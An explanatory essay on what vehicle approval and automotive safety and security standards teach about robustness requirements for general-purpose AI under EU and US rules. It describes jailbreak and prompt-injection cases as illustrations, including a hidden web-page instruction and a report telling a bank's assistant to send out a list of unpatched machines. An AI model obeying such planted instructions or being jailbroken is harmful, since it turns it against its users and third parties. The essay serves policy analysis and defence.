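# What vehicle approval teaches about adversarial robustness requirements for general-purpose AI

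## Background: fooled sensors, jailbroken models and the rules for each

Adversarial robustness is a machine-learning system's ability to keep working as its makers intend when someone tries to make it fail. An adversarial input is one that someone has designed to make the system err or misbehave, unlike fog, worn paint or clumsy wording, which cause errors by accident. Researchers have studied adversarial inputs in image recognition for more than a decade, and a related problem affects the large language models behind chatbots and AI agents.

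In cars, the problem falls under long-established product regulation. In Europe, Japan and many other places, a manufacturer may not sell a new car model until an authority has approved it, and the approval now covers cyber security. General-purpose AI models have no equivalent. The European Union and several American states require, or will soon require, the largest developers to assess and limit severe risks from their models, but these laws contain little about how well a model must resist someone determined to misuse it. Those who will have to write that requirement, and those who will have to judge whether a company has met it, can use vehicle regulation as a precedent, though differences between cars and AI models limit how much they can borrow.

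### How a sticker fools a sign classifier

A car's camera records each image as a grid of pixels, each stored as a few numbers for colour and brightness. A classifier is a program that uses these numbers to score every kind of sign it can recognise, then reports the sign with the highest score. Engineers train it by adjusting millions of internal numbers, called weights, until it scores a large collection of labelled photographs correctly, rather than by writing rules such as "stop signs are red and have eight sides". The trained classifier identifies ordinary signs well, but it may rely on different patterns from those a human driver would use, and nobody can tell which patterns it uses just by looking at the weights.

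A calculation with invented numbers shows why this leaves room for an attacker. Suppose that on a clean stop sign the score for "stop" exceeds the score for "speed limit 80" by 4 points. A sticker covers 500 pixels, and changing any one of them can move that lead by only 0.01 points. If somebody picks the sticker's colours so that every change reduces the lead, the effects add up to 500 × 0.01 = 5 points, and the classifier outputs "speed limit 80". If mud covers the same 500 pixels, some changes reduce the lead and others increase it, so they mostly cancel, and the typical net effect is about 0.01 × √500, or 0.22 points. Real classifiers are more complicated than a sum, and mud does sometimes fool them, but this difference explains how a classifier can work through years of dirt and bad weather and then fail on a sticker that a human driver would barely notice.

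In the late 2010s, academic researchers showed that stickers on real stop signs could make image-recognition software misread them. Such a sticker is a physical perception attack, an adversarial input that someone places in the world for a vehicle's sensors to pick up. Another example is a false laser return, which makes a laser-ranging sensor register an object that is not there.

*AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research, standards and law, offers little hope that manufacturers can currently prove mathematically that no such sticker exists. Modern driving systems combine several complex networks, and their behaviour depends on both their training data and the data they encounter on the road. The survey also points out that fine-tuning, further training to fit an existing model to a particular task, changes the weights and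 so makes earlier validation obsolete. Without a proof, manufacturers have to rely on testing, but even a long ordinary test drive will encounter few of the inputs that only an attacker would produce.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, such as writing, programming, translating and answering questions, and other companies can build it into their products. Today's leading examples are large language models, which take in text (and often images) and produce text. Many can also act as agents that browse the web, run programs or send messages for the user.

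Because the same model can help with almost anything, developers surround it with safeguards against misuse. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Separate classifiers screen its inputs and outputs. Access controls limit who may use which abilities, and developers monitor use for signs of abuse over time.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model so that it does what its safeguards are meant to prevent. For example, a school sets up an AI mathematics tutor and instructs it never to give final answers. A pupil asks it for a short play in which a teacher reads the answer sheet aloud, and the tutor writes the play, answers included. The tutor complies because the request does not closely resemble the kind it learned to refuse. This happens without a malfunction or anyone breaking into a computer. If the same trick also drew out the answers in every other subject, it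 would be a universal jailbreak, a single method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour. Universal jailbreaks worry developers most because whoever finds one can reuse it and share it.

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that a model reads during a task, turning the model against the person it is working for. For example, a traveller might ask an assistant to compare three restaurants from their websites. One site contains an instruction, in white text on a white background, for any AI system to recommend that restaurant above the others, and the assistant follows it. The model receives the traveller's request and the restaurant's page in the same stream of text, and it has no fully reliable way to determine whose instructions to follow.

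The attacker in a jailbreak is the user, whereas in a prompt injection a third party attacks the user by leaving something where the model will read it. Prompt injection is therefore more like the sticker on the stop sign than jailbreaking is, even though most debate about the misuse of powerful models concerns jailbreaks.

### How vehicles get approved

Type approval is an authority's permission to sell a vehicle model. The authority examines documents and a sample vehicle, and its approval covers every vehicle of the same type. UNECE's *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) is the current version of the cyber security rule that countries first agreed through the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe in 2020. It counts vehicles as one type if they share the manufacturer's designation and the essential features of their electronics and external interfaces. Each approved vehicle carries a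 mark, a letter E in a circle followed by the number of the country that granted the approval. The United States has no type approval for cars, and manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards.

Engineers also follow technical standards, voluntary in themselves, that divide up the ways a vehicle can become dangerous. For example, a car with automatic braking might fail to react to a stop sign.

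- The cable from the camera may have come loose. Faults like this, in hardware or software, are the business of ISO 26262, the standard for functional safety.
- Everything may be in working order, but the camera cannot make out signs against a low sun. ISO 21448 covers such design shortcomings. Its subject is the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF: freedom from unreasonable risk when nothing is broken but the design is not good enough.
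- An intruder may have got into the car's network and altered the camera's images. ISO/SAE 21434 sets out how to engineer against cyber risk, from design through to the end of the vehicle's life. Part of the method is to rate how easy each attack would be (its attack feasibility) and how much harm it would do.

Unlike these three, UN Regulation 155 is law in the countries that apply it, including European Union members. A manufacturer first needs a certificate for its cyber security management system (CSMS), which is the set of company processes for handling cyber risk. It then needs an approval for each vehicle type.

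ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), published as ISO 21448, includes a table that assigns causes of danger to different standards. Shortcomings of AI-based algorithms fall under ISO 21448 itself, and attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities fall under ISO/SAE 21434. The introduction also lists a lack of robustness to variations in sensor input as a cause of danger, one that matters especially for functions that use machine learning. An attack that uses a sticker on a stop sign is hard to place because it exploits a design shortcoming, so it is disputable which standard should apply.

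A safety hazard is a potential source of harm that arises without anyone intending it, like the low sun. A security threat is a potential cause of harm through someone's deliberate action, like the intruder.

### The rules that now bear on general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act is the most demanding of the new laws. It places documentation and copyright duties on all providers of general-purpose models. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models "with systemic risk", in practice the most advanced ones. These providers must evaluate their models, including through adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft and tampering. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules have applied to newly released models since 2 August 2025, and providers of models already on the market by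 then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

Enforcement began a year after the duties took effect. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about Article 55 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission had also asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on recent safety incidents and on how they had changed their security and safety practices in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

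Most large providers show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories; xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which corresponds to Article 55. Under that chapter, a developer decides in advance how much risk it will accept and leaves a safety margin. According to the overview by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the margin has to allow for the possibility that people will circumvent the safeguards. This is the closest current European rules come to a robustness requirement, and the developer decides how large the margin is.

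Three American states have passed laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day:

- California's SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. Goodwin (2025), a law firm, explains that it requires the most advanced developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk and report critical safety incidents.
- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and large developers must register with the state by that date. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) gives a deadline of 72 hours for incident reports and fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations.
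- Illinois went further in July 2026. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act is the first of the three to make developers hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, point out. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the start of the framework and audit duties a year later.

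All three rely heavily on a document the developer writes for itself. An auditor in Illinois will be able to check whether a company has followed its own framework, but the audit will not set a standard for jailbreaks if the framework is vague about them.

At the federal level, the main measure is an executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cyber security agency to build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities. Developers may then choose to give the government early access to the strongest models for up to 30 days (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). The order states that it does not authorise mandatory licensing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but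 did not make it public, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). A benchmark of hacking ability does not measure how hard a model's safeguards are to get round.

Congress might still override the state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June that would do so for three years. New York nevertheless opened its registration portal in November.

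Neither the European Union nor the United States has type approval for general-purpose models. A developer in either place may have to document, test, report and answer questions, but does not need an authority's permission to release a model.

### Two running examples and eight decisions

The first example is a family car on sale in Europe. A camera behind the windscreen feeds a classifier that recognises speed-limit and stop signs. The car displays the signs it reads and adjusts its cruising speed to each new limit. When driver assistance is on, it slows for stop signs. The car also stores a digital map with speed limits. The driver must watch the road at all times and can always overrule the car. An attacker wants the car to misread a sign.

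The second is a hypothetical general-purpose model that is very good at finding software flaws and working out how to exploit them. Its developer keeps the weights on its own servers and offers the model through a chat page and an interface for other companies' software. A bank's security staff would want the model to help repair the bank's systems, and a criminal would want it to help break in. The developer relies on refusal training, classifiers, access controls and monitoring to serve the staff and stop the criminal. The main attacker is a user with a jailbreak, but the model is also open to prompt injection because it reads web pages and files for its users.

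Models of this kind already exist. According to Uuk's summary, an open letter to EU leaders names Anthropic's Mythos as the foremost of several recent models with dangerous cyberattack capabilities.

A requirement for either product is in effect a robustness claim, a statement that a system keeps a specified property against a specified attacker under specified conditions. "The model is resistant to jailbreaks" is too vague to qualify, because it specifies no attacker or conditions, and no test could show it to be false. Turning such a statement into one an authority can check takes eight decisions.

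| Decision | For the car | For the model |
|---|---|---|
| Who owns the problem | Safety engineers, security engineers or both | The team that trains the model, the team that runs the safeguards, or the companies that build on it |
| Which attacker to plan for | A prankster with a printer, or an expert who has studied this classifier | A curious user, a criminal, or a well-funded group with months to spend |
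| What is at stake | A crash at a junction; a car that brakes for no reason | Many break-ins from one working jailbreak; honest security staff whom the safeguards turn away |
| What bounds the claim | Stated roads, speeds and weather | Less obvious, since users may ask for anything in any language |
| What to measure | Errors by the classifier, or what the whole car does | Refusals by the model, or what an attacker achieves against the whole service |
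| What the authority inspects | The manufacturer's processes, a sample vehicle or both | The developer's framework, the model itself or both |
| How to test the claim | A fixed set of altered signs, or testers who revise their attack after each failure | A fixed list of known jailbreaks, or testers who do the same |
| What follows approval | Updates and recalls for cars already on the road | Changes to a service that the developer still controls |

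The order matters because each answer narrows the ones after it. A test plan for the car depends on whether the attacker has a household printer or a copy of the classifier, and nobody will write one if the safety engineers and the security engineers each think the other group is responsible for sticker attacks.

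## Deciding whether an attack is a safety or a security matter

Many industries treat accidents and attacks as separate problems. In nuclear power, governments negotiated over safety and security separately, and the two fields ended up with different laws and different ways of sharing information. In *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe similar divisions in aviation, chemistry and power grids. They add that the International Atomic Energy Agency has recently suggested closer cooperation between the nuclear safety and nuclear security communities.

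The car industry has separate technical standards for safety and security, and the sticker on the stop sign falls close to the boundary between them. It matters which group handles the attack, because safety engineers and security engineers use different methods and ask for different evidence.

### Where the vehicle standards draw the line

ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, covers functional insufficiencies, which are gaps in a specification or limits in technical performance (ISO, 2022). An insufficiency does no harm until some feature of the driving situation, called a triggering condition, activates it. In ISO's example, a car on a highway brakes because its emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead. The insufficiency is poor classification, and the triggering condition is whatever made the sign look like a vehicle.

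The standard also covers misuse that a manufacturer could reasonably foresee. For example, a driver might switch on a highway function in town, and the car then fails to react to a stop sign, or a driver might fall asleep while the car steers itself. ISO's definition of misuse leaves out deliberate alterations to the system and any use intended to cause harm. The standard's scope also excludes cyber security threats and what ISO calls feature abuse, meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use.

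Attacks fall under ISO/SAE 21434, *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), which covers the electrical and electronic systems of production vehicles, including their components and interfaces. The analysis starts from assets, defined as anything of value that has a security property, such as integrity, whose loss could lead to damage. Neither the scope nor this definition requires an attacker to break into a computer, so a manufacturer could list correct sign readings as an asset and treat a sticker on a sign as a threat to their integrity. But the standard does not prescribe particular technical solutions, and another manufacturer could carefully analyse its car's networks, radio links and update servers without considering a piece of printed paper at the roadside.

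The newer ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), gives guidance on AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ISO can issue faster than a full standard. Its scope covers undesired vehicle behaviour that results from "output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors" in AI elements, and neither includes nor excludes deliberate manipulation. On a plain reading, a misread sign is an output insufficiency whatever caused it. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) report in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* that ISO/PAS 8800 lists robustness among a model's safety-related properties and recommends robustness testing and redundancy.

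The narrower reading also has some support. ISO describes the document as a tailoring or extension of ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, and its table of related publications lists both but not ISO/SAE 21434. A manufacturer could conclude that ISO 21448's exclusion of cyber threats carries over. ISO marked the document for revision in February 2026, so the committee could settle the question in the revision.

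### Why the sticker fits neither standard neatly

Someone can deliberately make a car misread a stop sign, without hacking anything, by putting a sticker on the sign. The car's software and wiring stay exactly as the manufacturer delivered them, and the camera takes an accurate picture of the sign.

In ISO's table of which standard covers which cause of danger, the classifier's weakness therefore points to ISO 21448 and the person with the sticker to ISO/SAE 21434. The table also puts the effects of passive infrastructure around the vehicle, which would include a traffic sign, under ISO 21448. The case for ISO/SAE 21434 depends on whether a classifier's sensitivity to certain patterns counts as a security vulnerability, a term the table does not define.

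The reflective film on an old sign could also peel in a way that happens to produce the same image as the sticker. The classifier would make the same mistake, and the car would drive through the same junction. Peeling film is a triggering condition under ISO 21448, while the sticker arguably falls under the exclusion for cyber threats. An engineer who looked only at the camera's recording could not tell which standard applied.

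Classifying an attack as a safety or a security matter affects how engineers decide that the car is good enough. In SOTIF work, they set an acceptance criterion, such as one accident per so many kilometres, which they may derive from traffic statistics. They then set a validation target, such as a certain number of hours of driving without hazardous behaviour. This approach assumes that triggering conditions occur at a fairly steady rate. As Qi and colleagues explain, an attacker invalidates that assumption, because a failure that happens by accident one time in a million may happen every time for someone who controls the conditions.

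Suppose, using invented numbers, that in one of every million encounters with a stop sign, dirt happens to form a pattern that the classifier misreads. If 100,000 cars of this type each pass ten stop signs a day, there will be about one misreading a day, somewhere on the continent. If somebody then copies the pattern onto one sign at a junction that 50 of these cars pass each day, there will be 50 misreadings a day at a place the attacker chose. A long endurance test could support the estimate of one accidental misreading a day, but it would provide no information about the 50 caused by the attack.

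Security engineers are used to attackers who choose the worst case, but many of their usual remedies do not help here because there is no password to strengthen or network port to close. Better training data, a second sensor or a comparison with the map would help, and those are decisions for the people who design the car's perception.

### Bringing attacks into the safety analysis

One solution is to extend the safety process to cover attacks. Shimizu, Suzuki and colleagues proposed this in *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021), after finding that neither standard covered sensor attacks. ISO 21448 (SOTIF), then still a preliminary specification, already excluded security. The researchers, most of them at Mitsubishi Electric, argued that SOTIF's focus on the performance limits of sensors makes it suitable for assessing how a car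 behaves when someone interferes with those sensors.

Their method builds on STPA (system-theoretic process analysis), a technique for finding accidents that can happen even though every component works as designed. They applied it to a car with automatic emergency braking:

1. They wrote down five safety constraints. According to one, the car must brake within a set time when the nearest object ahead is within a set distance.
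2. They listed the ways in which a control action could break a constraint, such as braking too late or stopping the braking too soon. There were 21.
3. They described 15 scenarios that could lead to these failures, for example that emergency braking does not work because a sensor fails.
4. They collected published attacks on radar, cameras and laser sensors, sorted them into 11 types by effect, and matched them to the scenarios. This produced 102 attack scenarios.

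Attackers become relevant only at the fourth step. The first three steps are the same whether a camera misses a pedestrian because of fog or because of an adversarial patch, so a safety team can reuse most of its existing work.

The researchers then ran some of the scenarios in a simulator. In one, a pedestrian stepped out from behind parked vehicles while an attacker jammed the car's radar. With radar alone, the car didn't detect the pedestrian until it had almost reached them, and it hit them. When it combined the radar with a camera, it stopped in time. Another experiment varied how many detections the car needed before it treated an object as real. Requiring two detections out of two led to fewer crashes under jamming than requiring nine out of twelve, but it sometimes made the car brake too early.

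These results come from a prototype simulation of one braking system, so they provide little evidence of how well real cars would withstand attacks. They do show that ordinary perception design, which safety engineers already work on, can determine whether an attack succeeds. Security engineers would notice a gap in the method, which draws on a list of known attacks and does not search for new ones.

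Pavlitska and colleagues run safety and security analyses side by side. The safety analysis follows ISO 26262 and rates how severe a hazard is, how often the car is exposed to it and whether a driver could control it. The security analysis uses the impact and attack feasibility ratings from ISO/SAE 21434. Both start from the same description of the perception system, and the researchers apply both to five weaknesses of neural networks, including poor robustness and poor generalisation to new situations.

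One example is a sticker on a vehicle that makes the network detect an empty road. The security analysis rates the impact as high, the feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get physically close, and the overall risk as high. The safety analysis sets the goal of making perception robust to manipulated inputs. It also takes into account that a highly automated car has no driver to fall back on. In the family car from the first running example, a driver who must watch the road might still step in, which would lower the safety rating.

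The safety and security analyses largely agree on the sticker but differ on other weaknesses. A network may report something physically impossible, such as a pedestrian floating in mid-air. Pavlitska and colleagues judge the safety impact of such outputs to be relatively low but the security risk to be higher, because an attacker can provoke them deliberately. Similarly, a network that nobody can explain is not directly hazardous, but it makes it easier for an attacker to cause errors that go unnoticed. A manufacturer that ran only the safety analysis would give both weaknesses low priority. The ratings are qualitative, so other teams might rank individual weaknesses differently, but the disagreement between the two methods is a good reason to run both.

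### How researchers classify jailbreaks

Jailbreaks raise the same question for general-purpose models, and researchers disagree about the answer. Those who classify jailbreaks as a security problem point to the adversary. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines AI safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and AI security as its resilience against intentional attacks. A tool that works well against accidents may be useless against an adversary. In the paper's example, Alice sends Bob a message with a checksum, a short number calculated from the message, which Bob can recalculate to detect damage from a noisy line. A forger can alter the message and calculate a new checksum to match, so Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key.

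By this definition, a chatbot that gives a patient wrong medical advice because of poor training data has a safety problem. Someone who manipulates a model into bypassing its filters and writing malicious code exposes a security problem. Lin and colleagues call the second case prompt injection, although most people would call it a jailbreak when the manipulator is the user.

Qi and colleagues present another security argument that does not depend on how much harm results. When they wrote, critics of jailbreak research were objecting that a jailbroken model's bomb-building instructions were too naive to be useful in practice. A security researcher could reply that the guardrail is a critical property of the system, so breaking it is a failure regardless of what the model then produces. Studying that failure early would also prepare developers for more capable models. Such models now exist,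 and the critics' objection does not apply to a model that can find and exploit real software flaws like the one in the second running example.

Others classify jailbreaks under safety, because the harm falls on third parties and the weakness is in the model's behaviour. When a criminal uses a jailbroken model to break into a bank, the victims are the bank and its customers, while the developer's servers still work and nobody has stolen the weights. As Lin and colleagues note, the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 counts preventing the use of AI for "nefarious purposes" as part of safety. The report reserves "security" for resilience to technical interference, such as cyberattacks or leaks of a model's source code. Hendrycks and colleagues placed many security problems under AI safety as early as 2021, according to Qi and colleagues, while at least one writer from the security community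 has treated safety as part of security.

Qi and colleagues think a jailbreak can involve both safety, which they define as protecting the world from the system, and security, which they define as protecting the system from attackers. When an adversary breaks a guardrail, security has failed, and if people outside the system are then harmed, safety has failed too. They ask those who manage AI risks to state both objectives explicitly, without imposing one set of definitions, because a vague label can lead people to overlook one of them. For example, academics might call for "AI safety" regulation and assume that it covers attacks, while the policymakers who write it use a narrower meaning that excludes them. Research funders have already made this distinction. The US National Science Foundation excluded work on securing systems against adversaries from its programme on safe learning-enabled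 systems, while DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded a separate programme on that subject.

The paper also recommends judging safeguards separately against accidents and against attacks. Refusal training that skilled attackers can get around is not worthless, because it may still prevent a great deal of accidental harm, but its success with ordinary users is not evidence that it stops criminals.

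These positions are closer in practice than their labels suggest. Lin and colleagues separate safety and security most sharply, but they too want developers to manage the two together. They point out that a successful attack can cause an accident, that a safety flaw can give an attacker an opening, and that repairing one flaw may create another. Training a model to resist attacks can also make it less accurate on ordinary inputs. The remaining dispute is mostly about which team should be responsible by default. Of the three answers, "both" is the best supported, but it doesn't settle whom a regulator should name in the requirement.

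### How the EU code divides the work

The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU code of practice that covers systemic risks, treats jailbreaks as a safety matter. Under Commitment 5, developers put in place safety mitigations that are "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", for example from jailbreaking or fine-tuning attacks. The suggested mitigations include filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. Commitment 6 covers security mitigations, which protect the model and the developer's physical infrastructure against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release.

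The security commitment is the more specific of the two. A developer must set a "Security Goal" that names the kinds of attacker it intends to keep out. An appendix lists measures such as encrypting stored weights, running background checks on staff who can access them, and isolating models so that they cannot copy themselves elsewhere. A developer that uses other measures must achieve the same objectives.

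The safety commitment has no equivalent goal, and its list of mitigations consists only of examples. The testing rules partly make up for this. Evaluators must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the misusers in the relevant risk scenario, and they must test safeguards more thoroughly the more the developer relies on them. But the developer writes the risk scenarios, so if it considers only unskilled misusers, the tests can be easier.

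If jailbreaks are classified under safety, a developer cannot use the existence of a stronger open model as a reason to stop defending against them. The security commitment, unlike the safety commitment, exempts a model if a more capable one is already available for anyone to download, presumably because there is then little point in guarding the weaker one.

The drafters knew about the two vocabularies, and explain in the glossary that they write "risk modelling" instead of "threat modelling" because the latter means something specific in cyber security. They also require each developer to define who is responsible for systemic risks at every level of the company. One way to comply is to make a senior executive, such as the head of research or product, responsible for managing the risks and have a different executive monitor that work. The first executive then has authority over both the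 safety team and the security team, which is a sensible way to stop each team from leaving a problem to the other.

The chapter does not mention prompt injection. The code deals with systemic risks, and it focuses more on models than on the products other companies build from them. A hidden instruction that hijacks one customer's assistant is neither a large-scale risk nor a theft of weights. The chapter could still apply if an attacker could hijack many assistants at once, but a developer would have to identify that scenario itself.

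### Working through four cases

A practical rule is to assign responsibility for the problem to the people who can change the part that failed, and to require them to collect both safety and security evidence. The table applies the evidence requirement to four cases.

| Case | Evidence a safety engineer would want | Evidence a security engineer would want |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal jailbreaks the model to attack a bank | How much harm the model's help could add | How much effort skilled testers need to get round the safeguards, and whether monitoring detects them |
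| A supplier's file contains hidden instructions for the bank's AI assistant | Which harmful actions the assistant can take without asking anyone | Which of the texts it reads an outsider can write or change |
| An innocent user receives the same dangerous output as the criminal | How often this happens across a realistic sample of requests | Whether someone could turn the accidental wording into a reliable jailbreak |
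| Someone alters a road sign | How often dirt, damage and unusual signs cause misreadings, and what the car then does | What changes an attacker could make, and whether testers succeed when they revise their attempts |

When a criminal jailbreaks a model, the developer's safeguards team should be responsible for dealing with it. Only the developer can retrain the model or adjust its classifiers, and it can watch for the same jailbreak across all its customers.

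ISO's definition of misuse for vehicles excludes use intended to cause harm. This matters little for cars, because drivers rarely want to crash. But the main attacker of a general-purpose model is a user who intends harm, so a requirement that copied this definition would leave out the most important case.

If neither the safety team nor the security team takes responsibility for testing jailbreaks, both may report accurate results without anyone having tried a serious jailbreak. The safety team may report that the model refuses nearly all plainly worded harmful requests, and the security team may report that the weights are well protected.

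Suppose a member of the bank's security staff asks an AI assistant to summarise incident reports from suppliers, and one report contains a hidden instruction to send a list of the bank's unrepaired computers to an outside address. Lin and colleagues would call this a security matter, since a third party is attacking. But as with the sticker, the attacker has not broken into anything, because the assistant read the instruction in a report it was asked to summarise.

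Several companies could prevent the harm. The model's developer can train it to be less likely to follow instructions in documents. The company that built the assistant let it send messages without approval, and the bank decided which files to give it. Car manufacturers have a similar problem with their many suppliers, and the ISO/SAE cyber security standard has a clause on dividing responsibilities between customer and supplier. This part of the vehicle approach transfers well to AI. A requirement could make the developer responsible for measuring how easily documents mislead the model, and the assistant's maker responsible for limiting what a misled model can do. Without a written division of responsibilities, each company may assume that another is filtering the files. A regulator that relied on the EU code might not notice this gap, because the code doesn't cover the subject.

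**The innocent user.** A hospital technician asks, in a mix of Danish and program code, whether an old server has a known flaw, expecting a yes or no. The safeguards fail to recognise the unusual phrasing, and the model writes a working attack program. He takes it for a harmless test and runs it, and the server goes down.

Under a definition based on intent, this is a safety failure, even though the criminal got the same output. Qi and colleagues acknowledge a grey area between the two, because some users provoke a system out of curiosity or for fun, as they did with Microsoft's chatbot Tay in 2016. The same safeguards team should handle the technician's case and the criminal's, since the same classifier failed in both. If the company sends them to different teams, the safety team might record a rare mistake and the security team might close the report because there was no attacker. The odd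 phrasing would then still work for the next person who found it, who might be a criminal.

The engineers who design the car's perception should be responsible for handling altered signs as part of their SOTIF work, because they can retrain the classifier or add other sources of information. Security engineers should describe the attacker and try to defeat the improved system. ISO's definition of a triggering condition does not depend on who created the condition, so the existing process can cover a sticker placed by an attacker, although the standard does not require it to.

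If neither the safety group nor the security group takes responsibility for a sticker on a road sign, the manufacturer can complete both sets of documents without covering it. The safety group excludes the sticker as a cyber threat, and the security group omits it because nobody gains access to the car's systems. After a crash, investigators might find that the company never tested an altered sign.

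The authority can avoid this by describing the failure without mentioning its cause. For the family car, it might require that a single misread speed-limit sign never make the car accelerate beyond the limit stored in its map. The same rule would then cover mud, peeling film and stickers, and the manufacturer would need evidence about each. The stop sign needs a separate rule because this car's map contains speed limits but no stop signs, so if the classifier misses one, only the driver can notice.

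## Describing the attacker

No car or AI model can withstand every attacker, so a requirement has to specify which attackers it covers. Car security engineers start by estimating how much effort an attack takes. Few people will carry out an attack that requires a laboratory and a year of work, but one that anyone can copy in an afternoon needs attention before the car goes on sale.

ISO/SAE 21434 expresses the result as an attack feasibility rating with four levels, from very low to high. Manufacturers can choose their own method, but an annex describes three examples. The most detailed is the attack-potential method, which comes from the security evaluation of IT products.

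### How the attack-potential method works

The analyst awards points for five kinds of difficulty and adds them up. More points mean a harder attack, and so a lower feasibility rating. Breier and Hou (2026), in *Automotive Hardware Attacks*, list the standard's example values:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to a day 0, a week 1, a month 4, six months 17, longer 19 |
| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, several experts 8 |
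| Knowledge of the target | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke items 9 |

A total of up to 13 points means high feasibility, 14 to 19 medium, 20 to 24 low, and 25 or more very low.

Elapsed time covers finding a weakness, developing the attack and carrying it out. Knowledge of the target refers to how closely the manufacturer guards the information an attacker needs. The window of opportunity describes how easily and for how long the attacker can get access.

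Many attacks have several steps. For these, *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (Dantas, Nigam and Ruess, 2020) takes the hardest value for each factor across all the steps. In its example, an attacker switches off a car's headlamps at night through the car's mobile-phone connection. The slowest step takes an expert 14 days, and another step requires restricted information. With the values in the table, the attack scores 4 + 6 + 3 = 13 points, the highest total that counts as high feasibility.

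The analyst then combines feasibility with impact to get a risk value from 1 to 5. *Integrating of Attack Patterns and Threat Modeling to Support Security Analysis* (Marques, Villela and colleagues, 2026) uses a matrix adapted from the standard. In this matrix, an attack with severe impact has a risk value of 2 if its feasibility is very low and 5 if it is high.

### Rating a sticker on a stop sign

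Suppose somebody wants to design a sticker that makes the family car misread a stop sign. The levels below are invented for illustration.

1. The attacker buys a camera unit of the same type and spends up to six months studying it and trying out designs (17 points).
2. The work takes an expert in machine learning (6 points).
3. The attacker needs no confidential documents, because the camera unit reveals enough (0 points).
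4. The sign stands on a public street, and attaching a sticker takes a minute or two (1 point).
5. Testing the camera indoors requires specialised equipment (4 points).

The total of 28 points means very low feasibility. Even with a severe impact, the risk value is only 2, so the manufacturer might rank the sticker near the bottom of its list of risks.

Now suppose the attacker posts the design online, and a teenager prints it and sticks it on a sign. This takes less than a day and an ordinary printer, and requires no expertise or secret information. Only the window of opportunity adds a point. Feasibility is now high and the risk value is 5, although the car has not changed.

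Breier and Hou found the same sensitivity when they rated attacks on car electronics. In one attack, the attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to disturb a chip while it checks a software update. The first person to develop this attack scores 27 points, which means very low feasibility. Someone who follows the published procedure scores 11 (high feasibility) when working on their own car or a spare part, 15 (medium) in a repair shop with a few days' access, and 21 (low) when tampering secretly with a stranger's car.

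They recommend rating the follower, who reuses an attack someone else discovered, by default, because cars stay on the road for well over a decade and attack procedures become available in that time. Evaluators of smart cards already rate the discovery of an attack separately from its reuse, but ISO/SAE 21434 does not. Adding this distinction is probably the most useful change a regulator could make to the method for stickers and jailbreaks.

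The choice of scale can also change the result. In the standard's example, going from one month to six adds 13 points, while going from a week to a month adds only 3. *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems* (2023) uses a similar scale but gives 10 points for up to six months instead of 17. On that scale, the sticker's designer would score 21 points, and the feasibility would be low instead of very low.

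Assumptions about inside knowledge matter just as much. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024) used its own adaptation of the method to rate the attacks in 35 research papers on cameras and image processing. Most attacks with stickers, printed images or specially made objects were rated low risk, even though many could cause severe harm. Several of them assumed that the attacker had full knowledge of the system, which alone is worth 11 points. Some attacks with lasers and projectors needed no such knowledge and were rated high risk, despite requiring specialised equipment.

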